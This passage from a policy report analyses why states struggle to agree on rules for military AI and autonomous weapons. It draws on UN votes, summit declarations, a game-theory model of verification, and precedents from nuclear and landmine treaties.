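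A government may vote against a resolution even when it accepts the idea behind it. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Britain, France and the United States voted against, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi of China had made a similar commitment in November 2024. The nuclear powers seem more willing to state this rule themselves than to let other countries demand it of them.

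### Can public opinion move governments?

Voters' anger about military AI can affect diplomacy only if officials respond to public opinion. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) reports a relevant experiment, in which British members of parliament and American and British officials in policy roles read realistic scenarios involving nuclear weapons. The scenarios varied in how much of the public supported a nuclear strike. When public support was high, participants were notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none, and they thought their national leaders would be more willing to order a strike.

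Public support mattered less to the participants when the enemy had already used a nuclear weapon. Officials might likewise listen to voters about autonomous weapons in peacetime but pay less attention once an enemy was using them. The analogy is limited because the participants were judging a strike, not a treaty. They also knew exactly how many people supported the strike, whereas a minister usually has to guess what voters think of a subject they seldom discuss.

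The experiment also shows that public opinion can remove restraints as well as impose them. In a 2017 study, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that nearly 60% of Americans would back a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Yet a study published in 2022 found that 65% of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through the UN treaty that bans them. In many countries people support both nuclear deterrence and disarmament, so a politician can find public backing for either. Answers about autonomous weapons also depend on whether the question mentions a ban or soldiers' lives.

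Governments often act against majority opinion on these subjects. The United States has never joined the nuclear ban. Turkey and China abstained in the UN vote on autonomous weapons in December 2025, although majorities in both countries had opposed the weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll. Majorities in Russia and the United States, the two states that did most to prevent negotiations, had also opposed the weapons in that poll.

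These gaps show that public opinion puts little pressure on anyone when people don't act on it, though public pressure may still work when they do. Few people choose a president because of a policy on autonomous weapons, and Russian and Chinese voters have little power to remove their leaders. Opposition in polls was already widespread in 2017, before AI had much of a role in war, so public opinion cannot explain why the United States changed its vote in 2025.

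### Fear of losing an advantage

At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". They wanted responsible limits, but not limits that would bind them and leave their adversaries free. An invented example shows how success on the battlefield can create this problem. Two rival states must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. A higher number means a better outcome for one of the states.

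| One state's choice | Its rival gives the weapons up | Its rival builds them |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the weapons up | 3 | 0 |
| Builds them, and they are of little use | 2 | 1 |
| Builds them, and they are very effective | 4 | 1 |

If the weapons are of little use, a state that trusts its rival to give them up does best by giving them up too, because its payoff is 3 instead of 2. Agreement then depends mostly on trust. If the weapons are very effective, a state does better by building them whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both states therefore build them and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had if neither had built them.

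Inspections could solve this. If a state that cheated and got caught lost 2 points, and inspectors caught cheating with probability *p*, a cheat would expect 4 − 2*p*. Giving up the weapons is at least as good when:

3 ≥ 4 − 2*p*, or *p* ≥ 0.5

The inspectors would therefore have to catch at least half of all cheating. This would be difficult with autonomous weapons, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for a pilot's command, and a software update can turn one into the other after the inspectors have left. Inspectors who examined the software might find the change, but they would also learn how to defeat the weapon, so a state may refuse inspections even if it intends to keep its promise.

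Wars have almost certainly made governments think more highly of drones. Deen reports that Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, has called them "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". But most of the drones that impressed him have human pilots, and governments are partly guessing when they assume that removing the pilot would bring another large advantage. Under the logic of the table, a mistaken belief that autonomous weapons are effective harms the chances of agreement as much as a correct one.

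The fear doesn't prevent every agreement. When Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, neither had to give up anything he wanted or stood to gain much by cheating. States may find it easier to agree on other narrow limits like this than on rules for all autonomous weapons.

### Military and civilian summits

Since 2023 governments have held one series of summits on military AI and another on civilian AI, and each summit ended with a voluntary declaration. Many of the same governments took part in both, so comparing the two series gives some idea of whether military AI is harder to agree on.

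| Summit | Subject | States that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Military | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Civilian | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Military | 61 | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Civilian | About 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Military | 35 | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Civilian | More than 80 | Yes | Yes |

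Agreement on military AI weakened over the three years, while support for the civilian declarations grew. The 2026 meetings are the most useful comparison because they took place in the same month, amid the same rivalry. At A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the military declaration. About two weeks later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the civilian one in New Delhi. The military subject therefore probably made agreement harder. But the New Delhi declaration required little of states, and India invited many more countries than Britain had invited to Bletchley Park, so the number of endorsements is only a rough measure of how much states agreed.

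The Iran war cannot explain the result at A Coruña, because it began more than three weeks afterwards. Some delegates there said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitate to sign. The absence of the United States also mattered because it had once led these efforts. In February 2023 it proposed a Political Declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy. The declaration asks armed forces to train the people who use such systems, to have senior officials review the riskiest ones and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, though neither Russia nor China had. Most of the 58 joined while AI was in use in Ukraine and Gaza, so wartime use did not stop them from endorsing rules they could apply in their own way.

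### Civilian rules that leave out armed forces

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024, and that treaty also excludes national defence. Both exclusions come from limits on the organisations' authority, not from alarm about AI weapons. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to its members, and the Council of Europe has had no authority over national defence since its creation in 1949.

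Agreements on AI can be easier to reach when they leave out military use. Israel and the United States were among the ten parties that signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty on the first day, although Israel was at war in Gaza and neither country would accept binding rules on autonomous weapons. They might not have signed if the treaty had covered defence. The UN General Assembly took the same approach in August 2025 with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments. It set up both without a vote and limited them to non-military AI.

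The approach has not kept American support. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Because the panel has no authority over any weapon, American opposition must come from something other than military use, most likely the objection to UN involvement in AI that American diplomats had raised in 2025.

Separating military from civilian rules also leaves gaps. If a defence ministry buys software that picks out people in drone footage, the EU's AI Act does not apply as long as only the armed forces use it. If the police later use the same software to find someone in a crowd, the Act applies, but the developer may have spent years building it without the records and tests that the Act requires. A general-purpose model such as Claude has to meet the EU's rules when its maker sells it to European businesses, but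 those rules do not govern how an army uses it to choose targets.

The widest gap in the rules concerns decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender, the kind of AI that governments have used most openly to choose targets in Gaza and Iran. The main negotiations, in Geneva, are about autonomous weapons, so a treaty might not cover either system even if every state signed it. Civilian AI rules exclude both systems because they are military. Only the ordinary law of war and voluntary texts such as the Political Declaration cover them directly.

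Keeping military AI out of civilian agreements could weaken those agreements by making them look irrelevant, if people hear that governments are making AI safe while the same governments use it to select bombing targets. Nobody has measured this. A more obvious weakness is that the civilian agreements require very little. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" but no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed.

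Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, according to Al Jazeera. The response to his earlier deadline suggests that they may not meet this one. In 2023 he asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, as Stop Killer Robots reported, but two days before his new appeal they declined to start negotiating one. The civilian framework would not require any army to give up a weapon, but it would face the same American objection to global governance.

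### What nuclear weapons teach about alarm and agreement

Alarm about a weapon can also bring states together. The atomic bomb should have been the clearest case, because its effects were plain after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In June 1946, ten months after the bombings, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mining to reactors, and could inspect any country. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working.

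The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before inspections began. Each side asked the other to take the greater risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors while only the United States knew how to make a bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its advantage without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building bombs. Baruch also insisted that no country be able to veto punishment for violations, which would have left the Soviet Union unable to block punishment by a UN where the United States had more support. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

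Both governments were alarmed, but this gave each a stronger reason not to be the one without the bomb. Agreement came later and was narrower. The fallout that frightened Japan in 1954 also caused protests in other countries. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States banned all nuclear tests except those underground, but gave up no weapons. They could detect tests in the air from a distance, but could not agree on the inspections that an underground ban would need.

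Sharing civilian nuclear technology made a larger agreement on nuclear weapons possible. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which states founded in 1957 after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 built on this arrangement. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Almost every country joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did and North Korea left in 2003.

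The nuclear bargain tied civilian and military uses together, whereas agreements on AI keep them apart. States could copy the bargain by offering help with civilian AI to countries that accept limits on military AI. But the nuclear powers had something scarce to offer, and inspectors could measure the uranium they supplied. Anyone can copy an AI model whose weights are public, and people already use AI without their governments having promised anything. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because few companies make them and inspectors could count them, but a count would not show whether a country was using them for hospitals or for targeting.

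### The landmine ban

Landmines are a closer and more encouraging precedent. The campaign to ban them also faltered at first in Geneva, where the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on tighter rules for mines in 1996 but could not adopt a ban because they needed consensus. That October, Canada invited all willing governments to return a year later and sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines completely. Negotiators of this treaty did not need consensus, so they could refuse the exceptions the United States wanted. In December 1997, 122 states signed it.

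Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades before a treaty banned them, and that heavy use helped the campaign for a ban. Mines kept killing and maiming farmers and children long after wars had ended, and campaigners could show the public the survivors. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out of the treaty, but the trade in these mines almost stopped for more than two decades, even among countries that had not joined.

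Campaigners hope to repeat this with autonomous weapons. According to Deen, Rauf believes that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly ready to negotiate outside the Convention, but that their decision will depend on progress in 2027 and 2028. The 130 states that favour binding rules would be enough support for a treaty. It would not directly bind the United States, Russia or Israel, though it might make their suppliers and allies more cautious.

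Autonomous weapons are harder to campaign against than mines. Victims can recognise a mine, but the dispute over Minab shows how difficult it can be to tell what part software played in a death. Armed forces could also give up anti-personnel mines in the 1990s without losing much military capability, because most of the governments that signed the mine ban did not expect a major land war. Those governments expect AI to become more important in each future war.

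The treaty has also proved fragile since Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave it. That December the General Assembly still voted 159 to 1 to promote the ban, but 19 states abstained, the United Nations reported.

### Battlefield use or wider rivalry?

The landmine withdrawals are the clearest sign that a war can undo an agreement on weapons. The five governments cited the threat from Russia, but they had also seen minefields slow attacking armies in Ukraine, so even here the threat and the lesson from the battlefield are hard to separate. Finland, which borders Russia, had been in the treaty for more than a decade before the invasion and decided to leave only after the danger seemed much greater.

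Russia and the United States were already resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2018, years before armies used AI widely in Ukraine, Gaza or Iran. Those wars therefore cannot have started their resistance, though they may have strengthened it.

War may also have created support for rules. In 2013, after nine years of American drone strikes on its territory, Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It remains one of the most active countries in the talks. But a ban would also spare Pakistan an expensive competition with India, a larger and richer rival, so its position may owe as much to that rivalry as to the strikes.

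At the end of 2025, 46 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Another 26 joined them at the session in March 2026, according to Automated Decision Research. The United States and Israel had begun to bomb Iran with the help of AI shortly before the session, but the war may not explain the increase. One of the statements in this count came from the African members of the Convention as a group, and a group statement can add many states at once without any of them having changed its mind that month. The experts' mandate was also about to run out, which gave undecided governments a reason to take a position regardless of the war.

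To separate the effects properly, researchers would have to track each state's position every year and record when it used AI in war, came under attack or changed its government or alliances. But they would have too few cases, because only a few states have changed sides since the votes began in 2023. The most important of these, the United States, changed presidents between its last neutral or favourable vote and its first vote against.
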